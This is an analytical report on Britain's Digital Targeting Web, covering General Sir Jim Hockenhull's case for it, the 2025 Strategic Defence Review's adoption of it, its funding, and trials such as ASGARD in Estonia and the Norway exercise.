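# General Sir Jim Hockenhull and the Digital Targeting Web in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

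## Who is General Hockenhull, and what is a digital targeting web?

The Digital Targeting Web is a British plan to link the radars, satellites and drones that find military targets, across all the armed forces, with the people who decide what to do about them and the weapons and cyber tools that carry out the decision. The plan became policy through the Strategic Defence Review, an externally led study of British defence that the Ministry of Defence published on 2 June 2025. General Sir Jim Hockenhull was one of the plan's advocates in uniform. At the time he headed Strategic Command, which ran the capabilities that the navy, army and air force share.

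### Hockenhull and his command

Hockenhull is an intelligence officer. He joined the army's Intelligence Corps in 1986, after reading politics at the University of York, and spent most of his career in joint posts, which work across all three services. His official biography, the UK Ministry of Defence's *General Sir Jim Hockenhull KBE ADC Gen*, also lists ten years on operational tours and an exchange posting with the US Army. From December 2018 to May 2022 he was Chief of Defence Intelligence, in charge of the ministry's intelligence organisation. In that job he proposed publishing what Britain knew of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine. He recalled in a 2026 interview, The Record's *Britain's next war won't be an away game*, that almost nobody in government liked the idea, but that the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, backed him. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, the ministry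 released a map of the routes it expected Russian forces to take.

He took over Strategic Command that May. The ministry had created it in 2012 as Joint Forces Command and renamed it in 2019. The command listed among its parts the Permanent Joint Headquarters at Northwood, which commands joint operations, along with the special forces, Defence Intelligence, the medical services and the overseas bases. It also listed the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, and Defence Digital, which managed information technology across the ministry.

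On 1 September 2025 the ministry turned Strategic Command into Cyber & Specialist Operations Command (CSOC), with Hockenhull as its first commander. The UK Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Cyber & Specialist Operations Command*, presented CSOC as a fourth military command beside the Royal Navy, the British Army and the Royal Air Force, with more than 26,000 people at 130 sites. Much of Strategic Command's work carried over, but under a wider reorganisation known as Defence Reform, CSOC also gained the lead on targeting for the whole of Defence, as Hockenhull (2025) told a London arms fair on 9 September in *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*. The same reorganisation was to move Defence Digital to the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the ministry that now handles procurement. CSOC therefore answers to ministers for the web but does not own the central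 digital services on which the web depends. A 2026 briefing from POST, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, accordingly named both organisations as leading the work.

In December 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence announced Hockenhull's successor in *Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan appointed new Commander*. Magowan, a Royal Marine who had been deputy commander of Strategic Command from 2020 to 2022, was promoted to general and took over in March 2026. Hockenhull retired from the army that June. The December announcement gave CSOC's size as 22,000 people and 120 sites, noticeably smaller than in September, and gave no reason for the difference.

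### How armed forces choose a target

Military targeting starts well before anyone aims a weapon and continues after the weapon has hit. British forces follow NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which divides targeting into a six-phase cycle. The phases are easier to follow with an invented example, in which an enemy missile battery on a coast threatens merchant ships in a strait.

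1. Commander's objectives, guidance and intent. The commander sets out what the force has to achieve, here an open strait, and the limits on how it may go about it.
2. Target development. Staff work out which parts of the enemy's forces matter to that aim, check what and where they are, and put forward candidates. The battery is one. Its radar, its ammunition store and its headquarters may be others.
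3. Capabilities analysis. Staff compare the available means of dealing with each target: what each would probably achieve, and at what risk to civilians and to the force itself.
4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment. The commander approves a choice and gives the task to particular units.
5. Mission planning and force execution. Those units plan the mission in detail, check the target again and act.
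6. Assessment. Staff find out whether the action worked and whether the battery still threatens the ships. The answer feeds the next round.

When planners have known about a target for weeks, they can work through the cycle slowly, over a series of meetings, which NATO calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for that, such as a launcher that drives out of a shed. Forces then have to find, check, choose and strike much faster, using aims and rules the commander has already set. A digital web can help most with dynamic targeting, because if passing coordinates between headquarters takes an hour, the launcher may have left by then.

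POST describes the cycle as discovering a threat, acquiring a target, assessing the correct response and executing it. This fairly describes the middle of the cycle, where better connections save the most time. It omits the first phase, in which people decide what the force is for, and the last, in which they find out what it did. Faster links can also help people assess the results, but a network cannot set the aim.

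### Sensors, deciders, effectors and the fabric between them

A sensor is anything that detects a possible target or threat, such as a ship's radar, a satellite or a drone's camera. The deciders are the people, helped by software, who judge what the sensor has found and choose a response. An effector is whatever carries out that response. Effectors include weapons, but also jammers that drown out radars and cyber operations that shut down command networks.

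The common data fabric connects them. It is a shared layer that moves data between systems that different people built at different times for different purposes. The reviewers compared it to a well-designed transport network. It reduces the number of links that engineers have to build and maintain. If ten kinds of sensor each have to feed ten kinds of effector directly, that can take up to 100 separate links. If each of the twenty connects once to a shared layer, it takes 20, and a new drone needs one more connection instead of ten.

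The saving depends on every system describing the world in compatible terms. Two radars that use different clocks or map references may report one vehicle as two. The fabric also has to record how old, accurate and secret each report is, and who may see it. A vehicle's position is nearly useless without a time, because the vehicle may have moved since it was reported.

The Review's diagram shows the fabric surrounding the armed forces and connecting "any sensor, deciders, and any effector". The missing "any" before "deciders" may be an accident of drafting, but it makes sense because only particular people have the authority to use force. They can't be replaced by just anyone on the network, as one radar can be replaced by another.

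Descriptions of the web differ somewhat. A defence official told Janes (2025), a defence publisher, on the day of the Review that it would be a secure, cloud-based data system managed by artificial intelligence. The reviewers wrote only that AI would inform it. Hockenhull called it an ecosystem that would bring together targeting and command systems that are now fragmented, and stressed that it was not a single platform or product, or a software suite from one supplier. His description is the safest to keep in mind because it explains why nobody will be able to point to a finished web as they could to a finished ship.

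### From a ship's sensor to an F-35

The Strategic Defence Review gives a one-sentence example, which the UK Ministry of Defence repeated in a press release. A sensor on a ship or in space might identify a target, and an F-35 fighter, a drone or an offensive cyber operation might then disable it. Neither text describes the steps in between, but for the coastal battery they might be as follows.

A frigate picks up transmissions from the battery's search radar. Its receivers give the direction and character of the signal, but no reliable distance. The operator decides only that the signal deserves a report, and the ship has to pass on the bearing, the time, its own position and some measure of confidence. In a fixed chain, this sensor would serve only the frigate's own missiles. If the battery were beyond their reach, or the crew could not work out the range, the chain could do nothing more.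 The crew could still radio a headquarters, where somebody would type the details into another system.

In the web, the report reaches a headquarters that also has a satellite picture from that morning, showing launch vehicles beside a village. Software can detect that the frigate's bearing runs through the same spot. Analysts then judge whether the two reports concern the same battery and whether it is still there. To do this, they need the image, its coordinates and margin of error, and the time it was taken, all on a network cleared for secret material. If the picture is too old, they can send a drone to look. POST describes a similar case, in which a ground radar detects a suspected tank and a nearby reconnaissance drone confirms it. A chain with a single sensor has no second source to check against, so that sensor's mistakes pass straight to the weapon.

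The next step is to choose an effector, which requires data to flow the other way. The headquarters needs to know where the aircraft and drones are, what they carry, how much fuel they have and how soon they could arrive. An F-35 with a suitable bomb may be twenty minutes away. A small armed drone may be closer, and its lighter warhead may suit a target near houses, but it may not survive the flight. Software can rank these options. A fixed chain offers at most one weapon, so if that weapon is too large for a battery beside a village, the commander must either risk hitting the village or leave the battery alone.

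Listing a cyber operation alongside a jet as an option makes the web look more uniform than it can be. A bomb needs coordinates, whereas a cyber operation needs a way into the battery's computers, which specialists may have spent months preparing. Hockenhull told The Record that such an opportunity could be lost if someone updated a system. The Review also leaves offensive cyber operations to the National Cyber Force, a partnership between the military and the intelligence agencies, so a headquarters could ask for one but could not simply launch it.

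A commander with the necessary authority, normally with legal advice, then decides whether to strike, wait or leave the battery alone. The commander needs to know which weapon is recommended, how old the picture is, why the target is believed to be the battery, and what is known about the people in the village. POST describes the web as decision support for human operators, meaning that software sorts and recommends while a person decides. In one of its examples, a warship shoots down some of the drones approaching an island base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat from the rest before ordering an RAF jet to deal with them. In the tank example, the system matches the target to the best nearby weapon, but POST does not say who approves the shot.

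If the commander chooses the F-35, the order and coordinates must reach the aircraft in a format its computers accept, and corrections must follow if the vehicles move. The pilot can break off the attack if they see something the headquarters missed. Unlike a fixed chain, which fails when any link fails, the web lets the headquarters give the same target to the drone if jamming or enemy fire stops the aircraft, because the target data isn't tied to one weapon.

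Afterwards, the drone or a later satellite pass shows what the bomb did. A cyber operation leaves no crater, so evidence of its effect has to come from elsewhere. The frigate that first detected the search radar might report that it has stopped transmitting, but the radar's crew may simply have switched it off.

The fixed chain is still useful. A warship's air-defence system works much like one because, when a missile is seconds away, the crew wants the shortest possible path from radar to interceptor, without a distant headquarters in between. The web helps most when there is time to choose, or when the sensor that finds the target has no suitable weapon beside it. It also gives an enemy something new to attack. The reviewers expected the web to work while an enemy contests cyberspace and the radio spectrum, but losing shared data will disrupt a force that has learned to rely on it more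 than one that never had it.

### Earlier attempts

The basic idea is old. In 1940 the RAF's Dowding system took reports from radar stations and human observers and combined them into one picture, which controllers used to send fighters to meet German raids. When The Record raised the comparison, Hockenhull agreed that the underlying logic was not new.

A closer British precedent is Network Enabled Capability, a Ministry of Defence programme of the early 2000s. It drew on the American theory of network-centric warfare, which holds that forces that share information widely will beat forces that do not. The ministry wanted to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons, almost the same three elements as in the 2025 digital targeting web. Two decades later, the reviewers still found that Defence lacked consistently applied digital standards, which suggests that getting separate organisations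 to build to the idea has been harder than coming up with it.

Ukraine has gone further in practice. Its Delta system gives units a shared digital picture of the battlefield and includes a module, Target Hub, for planning and directing fire. POST cites Ukraine's digital ministry as saying that Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. The figure is the government's own, and "supported" could mean anything from assigning the weapon to showing the target on a map. Even a much lower number would mean the tool is in daily use in a major war. POST cautions that such systems differ from the British plan in structure and purpose. Ukraine built Delta for the war it is fighting, while Britain has to fit its web around three services' equipment and NATO procedures.

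## What case did Hockenhull make for it?

Hockenhull argued for connected forces before the Digital Targeting Web was named. In 2023 and 2024 he talked mostly about integration, by which he meant that the services should plan, buy and fight as one force, and mentioned targeting only briefly. He made his full case for the web in September 2025, when it was already policy, and added to it in an interview after he left the army.

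### Integration first

Hockenhull (2023), in *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote*, told industry at DSEI, London's biennial arms fair, that Defence would gain power by strengthening the links between the services. One of his examples was "linking sensors in one domain with effectors in another" (the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). He expected future operations to depend on sensing and deciding faster, and said better data would speed up decisions and make the forces more lethal. He also asked suppliers not to lock the ministry into their own products, and introduced the Integration Design Authority, a new team in his command that would set common technical standards. The speech contains most of the 2025 argument in scattered sentences, but it was mainly about recruiting digital specialists, working with partners and getting more out of the budget.

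Hockenhull applied the same thinking to equipment. In *Strategic Command and DE&S*, an article about the ministry's procurement body, he wrote that he could think of nothing the forces were buying that did not depend on other platforms. In November 2023, an MP on the House of Commons Defence Committee praised the Scottish base of the RAF's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft, which has training and maintenance under one roof (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Hockenhull replied that the aircraft also relied on ships, satellites and networks elsewhere, and that people in other places often combined and used its data.

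In his February 2024 speech *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain*, Hockenhull called driving integration his "most important role". He was speaking at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He said that cyber alone is rarely decisive. He knew of cyberattacks that had had some impact but struggled to name a decisive one, so he wanted commanders to combine cyber operations with other kinds of force. Secrecy made this difficult, because cyber and electronic warfare specialists tend to work in closed compartments. Commanders won't build a plan around a capability if they can't be sure it will be ready at the right place and time. Staff then add it at the last moment and never get full use of it.

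Before the Review, this was the closest he came to discussing the problem of choosing an effector. A headquarters can choose a cyber operation over a missile only if it knows that both are available. Shared data helps, but someone still has to authorise the headquarters to see what capabilities the specialists have, and better software won't remove that need.

### The argument of September 2025

When DSEI came round again, Hockenhull was in charge of delivering the web. His speech was partly an introduction to his new command and partly an appeal for industry's help. The reasoning in it comes to this:

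1. British forces have to be faster than their adversaries. Being faster than they used to be is not enough.
2. To become much more lethal, they have to make and carry out decisions faster and at greater scale, which they can't do without using their data properly. "You can't 10x lethality without it," as Hockenhull put it.
3. Their targeting and command systems, data and networks are fragmented.
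4. So the job is to connect these on a common digital foundation, which he called "a challenge of orchestration". No single supplier could provide the result, and there would be no stand-alone contract for it. The ministry would make a series of investments instead, with significant further money in 2027.

He expected the web to transform British warfighting by 2030, and named programmes already under way in all three services as components of it.

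In 2026, after leaving the military, he told The Record that the volume of missiles and drones worried him as well as speed. The task force that Britain sent to the Falklands in 1982 faced relatively few missiles, yet they sometimes overwhelmed its defences. Forces in Ukraine and the Middle East now face far more missiles and drones, and he thought only a shared information system could make sense of them quickly enough. He also wanted the web to reach beyond Britain, linking "anybody's sensor to anybody's shooter", so that a Dutch aircraft might strike a threat that a Royal Navy system had detected.

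### Faster than whom?

The point about relative speed is a good one and easy to underrate. British response times should be measured against how quickly the enemy acts. Suppose an enemy launcher fires and drives away within twenty minutes. If British forces cut their response from two hours to one, they have doubled their speed, but the launcher still escapes every time. If they cut it from twenty-five minutes to fifteen, they may hit it.

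Later in the same speech, Hockenhull dropped this measure and returned to the comparison he had set aside, asking for decisions "much, much faster and at greater scale than ever before". He also did not estimate how quickly any adversary finds and strikes targets, so his audience could not tell how much faster the web would have to be. His 2026 version of the measure is easier to apply because it is largely about defence, where a warning is useful only if it arrives before the missile.

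The argument also involves more than one kind of speed. The line about outpacing adversaries came in a passage about getting new ideas into service, which takes weeks or years. The web is supposed to shorten decisions that take minutes or hours. Grace Cassy, a member of the Review team, wrote in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that "tempo dominance", which she defined as the maxim that the side which learns and adapts fastest wins, ran through the thinking behind the Review. Hockenhull had drawn much the same lesson from Ukraine in 2023.

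A headquarters that can approve a strike in five minutes but needs a year to connect a new type of drone may do well in the first week of a war and badly by the second winter. Evidence that Ukraine's forces adapt quickly therefore doesn't show that approving strikes faster would bring Britain a similar advantage. It better supports building the web from parts that engineers can change.

### What if there is too little to fire?

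Hockenhull claimed that greater lethality is impossible without data. Even if that is true, data may not be enough to achieve it. He also gave no baseline for "10x".

A hypothetical headquarters with 300 long-range missiles that approves ten strikes a day, using one missile for each, can continue for a month. If a better network lets it approve 100 a day, it runs out in three days. That might be right if the strikes destroy the enemy's air defences at the start of a war, but in a long war it would leave the headquarters without missiles.

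Hockenhull knew about the munitions shortage. In 2023 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Britain's practice of buying just enough munitions, just in time, had limited "capability, our decision space and our options". He did not mention stockpiles at DSEI in 2025.

Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI study, make a similar point about targeting in general, that it achieves nothing if it assigns capabilities that don't exist or badly overstretches those that do. They argue that targeting requires capacity as well as speed. They also cite reports that the United States carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first twelve hours of its campaign in February 2026, followed by hundreds a day for five weeks. Those strikes relied on target information accumulated over decades. A network can move such information quickly, but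 someone must first collect it, and there must be a weapon for each target.

Hockenhull could reasonably reply that wasting a missile matters more when missiles are scarce, and that a headquarters that can see every available effector may send a cheap drone and save the missile for a harder target. In 2026 he said the web should "supercharge the rest of the investment", a more careful claim than the one about tenfold lethality because it assumes there is other investment to supercharge. Air Marshal Suraya Marshall, deputy commander of CSOC, was blunter in *Keynote address* (Marshall, 2026), telling a military symposium in March that the forces needed more tanks, artillery, warships and munitions, but that these would not decide a war without data and command systems behind them. On that view, the web makes a stock of weapons more valuable, but how much it can do still depends on the size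 of the stock.

### When the enemy attacks the network

Jamming is a more direct threat to the argument, because it can take away the speed the web is meant to provide. The best evidence comes from Hockenhull's own 2024 speech, in which he cited RUSI research from the previous summer showing that about 10,000 drones a month were failing in Ukraine's dense electronic environment. He said Russia had roughly one significant piece of electronic warfare equipment for every ten kilometres of front. He warned that uncrewed systems become "worthless" without effective protection, and that jamming was also making missiles, rockets and guided munitions less effective than expected. Britain had largely moved away from electronic warfare during twenty years of campaigning in Iraq and Afghanistan.

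If jamming cuts a drone's link, the headquarters simultaneously loses its picture of the target and perhaps the means of striking it. It may also keep working from the last report it received without realising how old the report is, and could then make quick decisions based on outdated information.

Marshall gave the fullest answer to this from inside CSOC. She shared Hockenhull's aims and called the web a "unifying central nervous system", but said that in modern war the digital backbone and the targeting web are often the enemy's primary target. In Ukraine both sides had attacked data links, command posts and satellite connections, as well as the power, cooling and cloud infrastructure that computers need. She argued for resilience by design, saying Defence should move from networks built for efficiency and coherence to ones with redundancy and several layers that engineers can modify quickly.

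This is a significant change to the plan, because redundancy is deliberate duplication, and earlier in the same speech Marshall had described CSOC's job as driving coherence and getting rid of duplication. The two aims can coexist if the services share data standards, so that any unit can read any report, while keeping separate radios, satellites and computing sites to carry the reports. But an official looking for savings in peacetime will see three ways of sending the same message and want to cut two of them, which could easily produce the kind of network that fails in war.

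Marshall also expected front-line units to make more decisions themselves, partly because events would move too fast for a distant headquarters. A unit that has lost its connection will need the same freedom. If the web works only when everyone can reach the centre, Hockenhull's argument holds only until the first serious attack on the web. It would still hold after an attack if units could carry on with stale or partial data and rejoin later, though they would act more slowly than he promised.

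### Orchestration without much power to compel

The best-supported claim in Hockenhull's argument is that British systems are fragmented. In October 2025, Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson wrote in RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* that the vast majority of the technology the web needs already exists, largely in silos. They added that the Ministry of Defence does not understand what its digital estate looks like, which makes it hard to list what needs connecting.

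The diagnosis is also old. General Sir Patrick Sanders, Hockenhull's predecessor at Strategic Command, said the forces had to move beyond a "fragmented, stove-piped and poorly governed environment" (Sanders, 2021, *UK Strategic Commander DSEI 2021 Speech*). Four years later, with the Integration Design Authority in place, Hockenhull was still describing fragmented systems. So the problem is real, but its persistence is a reason to doubt that naming a lead organisation will fix it.

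Hockenhull's objection to a single supplier makes sense. A company that owned the whole web could charge what it liked for changes, and the ministry would struggle to bring in a better product from a competitor. With many suppliers and shared standards, the ministry can replace one poor component and keep the rest. He told The Record that no digital targeting web exists to buy, and described the plan as "a federation of things".

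A federation needs someone with the authority to settle disputes. Hockenhull told his DSEI audience that CSOC's lead on targeting gave it the authority to "design and implement coherence". Sylvia and Thomson thought its position was weaker, because CSOC orchestrates but has limited authority to compel. When Kevan Jones, an MP and former minister, pressed Hockenhull in 2023 on rivalry between the services, he pointed to the Integration Design Authority and said that danger had focused the chiefs' minds. Jones found this reassuring, and recalled a meeting in which two chiefs had sworn at each other. Goodwill among the current chiefs is useful, but technical standards have to remain in force after they leave.

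The lack of a stand-alone contract also has a drawback. Sylvia and Thomson warned that without an end state or measurable objectives, it will be hard to judge the web's success beyond saying that the forces are "more" integrated. Hockenhull told The Record that, because uncrewed systems need so much data, he feared quite a lot of the other investment would be wasted if the underlying architecture was wrong.

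### Whose idea was it?

Officials attributed the web to lessons from recent wars and did not credit any one person. When the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced it in May 2025, the ministry presented it as part of learning from Ukraine, and a defence official told Janes that it drew on Ukraine, Gaza and other conflicts. Hockenhull had warned about this sort of reasoning in 2024, saying that if you screw up your eyes tightly enough, "you can learn any lesson you ...". He suspected that people were looking there for evidence to support what they already wanted.

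The web is open to the same suspicion, because the idea is older than the full-scale invasion. In September 2021, five months before the invasion, Sanders said at DSEI that Britain would gain its advantage in battle by learning to "orchestrate across domains at a tempo faster than the enemy". *The Battleweb*, from the British Army's research centre, describes an even earlier digitisation programme that aimed to link "sensors, deciders and effectors" and had one stage due in 2008. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* describes Britain's new concepts as looking like a rediscovery of the Revolution in Military Affairs, the American thesis of the 1990s that sensors, networks and precision weapons would transform war.

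The war in Ukraine can still be evidence for an idea that predates it. It shows that a shared picture of the battlefield is useful in a major war, and what jamming does to forces that depend on radio links. It is weaker evidence of how much Britain would gain. General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the Review's lead authors, told MPs that Britain and NATO "would not fight a war like Ukraine has to fight war", according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK cautions against over-learning Ukraine lessons*.

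Hockenhull claimed a modest role, telling The Record that he and his team were among the proponents of investment in targeting. techUK's notice for a 2025 industry day, *The warfighting challenge and the status of the UK targeting enterprise*, is consistent with that account because it placed the web inside a wider targeting programme led from Strategic Command. But the notice came after the Review and doesn't establish who proposed what. The phrase "digital targeting web" does not appear in his 2023 and 2024 speeches or his evidence to MPs. Nor does it appear on Defence IQ's *General Sir Jim Hockenhull* page, in the outline for a keynote on AI, sensors and decision-making scheduled for 30 April 2025, about a month before the Review.

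Hockenhull certainly had contact with the Review's authors. One of them, Barrons, chaired his RUSI speech in February 2024, according to RUSI's record of the event. But Barrons had led Joint Forces Command, the forerunner of Strategic Command, and hardly needed Hockenhull to introduce him to the subject. Filmer (2025), in *Decoding UK's strategic defence review*, reported that he regarded targeting webs as a universal concept, which NATO, China and the United States were also building. Cassy explained the Review's reasoning without mentioning Hockenhull. No known public document shows that Hockenhull influenced the recommendation, although a serving commander would normally have made such a case in private.

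## What did the Review adopt, and how much has been built?

The reviewers made the Digital Targeting Web Defence's "single digital mission". In recommendation 5 they asked for a minimum viable product (a first version with just enough in it to be useful) in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. By early December 2026 the ministry had a budget for the web, some early trials and plans for a coordinating office. No known public document confirms that anyone is using the first version.

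### What the reviewers asked for

RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* pointed out that most of the Review's targets concerned new institutions and processes. A capability with a date was therefore something of an exception, but it isn't entirely clear what the 2026 date applied to. According to Airforce Technology, the reviewers wanted the web to provide access to a Defence-wide Secret Cloud (shared computing and storage for secret material), "with a minimum viable product available in 2026". Ministers have since used "minimum viable product" for the first elements of the web, while the ministry used it for the cloud in its 2026 spending plan.

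The cloud could open on time and hold analysts' satellite pictures even if no software existed to match those pictures to a frigate's report. The trade association techUK pointed out that the cloud is an existing programme and not specific to the web. In October 2025 RUSI noted that it appeared to have already missed two deadlines.

The reviewers also wanted an external panel to advise on the work. No known public document shows that the ministry has set one up. The ministry has announced an AI Expert Advisory Group, but described it as a source of advice on AI across Defence.

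The web is also meant to make the ministry fix the digital foundations that everyone shares, which helps explain why it is called a *single* mission. In a passage that techUK quoted, the Review called for a "common digital foundation of data, synthetic environments, and networks". (A synthetic environment is a shared simulation for planning and training.) The ministry had been trying for years to build much of this through its Digital Backbone programme. techUK blamed the programme's setbacks partly on a lack of clarity about its purpose and who had authority over it.

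In October 2025 RUSI reported that officials hoped to use better targeting as a "forcing function" for fixing networks that other staff also use. If an army drone operator can't send a position to a naval headquarters because the two networks don't recognise each other's user accounts, there is a military reason to fix the accounts. Once they work, medics and supply staff can use them too. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, which Noah Sylvia published on 3 November 2026, called this use of targeting the web's second mission, arguably as important as faster targeting.

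The web needs the foundations it is supposed to bring about. The Backbone is meant to combine 11 sets of digital services, but POST warned in May 2026 that the Backbone's delivery plans were behind schedule. A 2027 deadline may speed up the engineering, but it may equally lead each armed service to connect whatever it already has and postpone the shared parts.

### How much of it is new?

Hockenhull's date of 2030 is compatible with the Review's date of 2027, since a limited web could work in 2027 and improve until 2030. He counted existing programmes as components of the web: the Army's ASGARD and RAPSTONE, the Navy's Strike Net and the RAF's NEXUS. That makes it harder to say what the Review added.

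ASGARD, which links soldiers' sensors, software and long-range weapons, is older than the Review. General Sir Roly Walker, speaking as head of the Army, said that the Army decided on it in August 2024 and had companies under contract by January 2025 (Walker (2025), *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*). RAPSTONE is mainly a way of buying equipment quickly. Forces News' *Army boosts Nato defences with hundreds of new drones* described a £25 million purchase under RAPSTONE that included one-way attack drones and electronic warfare kit. The purchase adds equipment that the web can connect, but it doesn't build the web itself.

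POST says NEXUS passes information between aircraft and ground units, and the ministry also describes it as a cloud-based command tool for air and missile defence. UK Defence Journal reported that by 2026 the minister Luke Pollard was naming a different programme, the Maritime Fighting Web, as the naval component. RUSI had classed both Strike Net and NEXUS as earlier efforts that had provided lessons for newer projects. The ministry treats ASGARD as part of the web, but a Janes photo caption from May 2026 described the web as being in use "as part of Project Asgard".

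Much of the web is older work under a new name, and officials have been open about this. Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, told an MP in a written answer in June 2025 that the web would bring together a "current disparate multitude of targeting systems and software" (Eagle (2025), *Military Intelligence*). UK Defence Journal described the web as an attempt to bring successive British integration efforts under one initiative. The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a guide for suppliers, lists building on existing assets among its principles. Reuse is sensible, since replacing every working system would cost far more and take far longer.

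Joining the systems up would be new, and there is less evidence of progress on that. Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*, told an MP in December 2025 that since mid-June the ministry had signed no contracts for the web's capabilities or equipment, only short-term ones for help with planning. In July 2026 another MP asked how far ASGARD, NEXUS, a project called BOYD and the rest of the web could work together. The Ministry of Defence replied, in *Military Intelligence* (2026), that engineers were "actively" aligning them to common standards and that full interoperability was "the intent". A month later Tollast and colleagues judged that linking any sensor to any effector was still more a vision than something forces could do in practice.

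### Who answers for delivery?

Several organisations share the responsibility. Besides CSOC and the National Armaments Director Group, each service remains accountable for its own targeting systems, as RUSI pointed out in October 2025. The Military Strategic Headquarters sits above them, under the Chief of the Defence Staff, and directs the design of the whole force. RUSI named no separate role for the Chief Information Officer, the ministry's senior official for digital policy.

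If an Army radio could not read a target report from an RAF aircraft in late 2027, CSOC would be accountable for the failure. But it might be unable to order changes to equipment run by the Army, the RAF or the National Armaments Director Group, which provides the network linking the radio and the aircraft. The Military Strategic Headquarters could order those changes, and RUSI suggested that it might have to issue directives on behalf of the Chief of the Defence Staff.

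In January 2026 Pollard told an MP that the ministry's plans included a Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to help coordinate work across Defence. Such an office can spot the radio problem early and bring the right people together, but its ability to settle the argument depends on its control of money and standards. RUSI's first recommendation in November 2026 was to give the web's leaders more authority and resources, so RUSI evidently thought they still had too little.

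### The money

The size of the original promise was unclear. In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence promised "more than £1 billion" in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. A few days later, in *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), it promised "up to £1bn". The second wording sets a maximum rather than a minimum, so the ministry could spend half that amount and still meet it.

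The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, which came out on 30 June 2026 after long delays, gave firmer figures.

| Spending on | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £1.8 billion |
| Digital Backbone | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £5.5 billion |
| Both together | 2030 to 2035 | at least £17 billion |

Ministers rounded the first figure up, and the Ministry of Defence's statement to MPs has it as "nearly £2 billion". Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, a report for Janes, called the £1.8 billion "additional". That is probably wrong. By techUK's account, the Plan added £740 million to the £1 billion agreed after the Review, which makes £1.74 billion, or about the total in the Plan. (techUK also put the Backbone's total at £1.8 billion, which conflicts with the ministry's £5.5 billion and looks like a mix-up with the figure for the web.)

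The £740 million covers targeting, imagery analysis, mapping, the Secret Cloud, and the protection of position and timing signals, which civilian trade and industry also depend on. techUK complained that the ministry had not specified what form these would take or which of them the extra money made possible.

A further £420 million is for parts of the Backbone that support the web. In the Plan, the Ministry of Defence talked about replacing fragmented networks. Its July answer to an MP, *Military Intelligence* (2026), was narrower. It described four urgent measures to make the Backbone more resilient, covering cyber defence, cryptography and the gateways between networks. The ministry withheld the details for security reasons. These measures have more to do with Marshall's concern that an enemy will attack the network first than with making targeting faster.

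ASGARD has its own budget, which techUK puts at £370 million to 2030, and the Plan lists ASGARD and the Maritime Fighting Web as separate programmes from the Digital Targeting Web. The £1.8 billion therefore probably excludes some of the cost of what officials count as the web.

About 70% of the planned money for the web and the Backbone would be spent after the first four years. Average spending on the two would rise from roughly £1.8 billion a year to about £3.4 billion. Later governments will have to find that money, and they may have other priorities. The ministry is also counting on more than £10 billion of efficiency savings across its whole budget by 2030.

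The ministry scheduled "full operating capability" for the later period. In October 2025, RUSI had understood the government to be promising it by the end of 2027. Ministers still say they will deliver a web by the Review's date of 2027, but it can now only be a partial one.

### What happened in Estonia

The most striking claims about what a British targeting network can do concern ASGARD. The Army tested a prototype in May 2025 during Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia, where British troops form part of NATO's forward land forces. Walker told RUSI's conference the following month that ASGARD had made 4 Brigade "capable of acting 10 times faster and 10 times further" than a year earlier. He said about 20 companies had taken part, and the brigade now had one-way weapons that could hit targets more than 250 kilometres away.

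The claim is the Army's own, and Walker did not explain how it was measured. "Acting" might begin when a drone first detects a vehicle or when staff confirm it is a target. It might end with the order to fire or with the impact. He gave no starting time in minutes and no number of trials, and did not say whether the opposing side jammed the links. No independent measurement is publicly known. Walker was more guarded later in the speech, saying the Army had "proved it, to a point".

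The exercise also changed several things at once, so it can show that the whole package works but not how much the digital links contributed. Much of the extra distance presumably came from the new weapons, which would fly just as far if a headquarters sent them coordinates by radio. The extra speed could have come from software, practice or having companies' engineers on hand.

Walker said that on Project Convergence, an American-led series of exercises, the staff of Britain's corps headquarters had cut the time to engage a target from 16 minutes to four by combining three software applications on a secret network. People sometimes mistakenly attribute this result to ASGARD. It is a more precise and better claim than the one made for ASGARD because it gives times before and after the change, but it too came from the Army without a published method.

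He added that the headquarters could kill ten times as many targets in a day. Cutting the engagement time from 16 minutes to four would explain only a fourfold increase, from 90 targets a day to 360, if the headquarters handled them one after another around the clock. The rest would have to come from shorter gaps between missions or from handling several at once. Walker said the software had reduced the mental load on staff between missions, which is consistent with shorter gaps, but he gave no figures for it.

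He gave a much smaller figure for ordinary units, saying the Army's new training system had cut the time from sensor to weapon by 33%. He acknowledged that not all soldiers were seeing the transformation yet. He also reckoned the Army would lose if it fought only from expensive crewed vehicles, "no matter the wizardry of our digital targeting web".

### Norway and the first version

The web had a trial under its own name in Norway with the UK Commando Force, the Royal Marines' raiding and Arctic warfare force. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who directs CSOC's Integrated Warfare Centre, told Janes in March 2026 that the trial had tested the web's "first evolution" and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year. Rozouvan reported no results from the trial. It shows that CSOC had something to try out with troops, but not how many systems the web connected or whether it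 saved any time.

In *Military Intelligence*, Pollard (2026) told an MP on 5 January that the 2026 product would consist of "the digitisation of selected targeting processes" and that officials were still working out the details. These processes could include paperwork, since the ministry used the Challenge Book to ask suppliers to help it move away from long, static documents. A first version might let staff keep a target's history, imagery and approvals in one live record.

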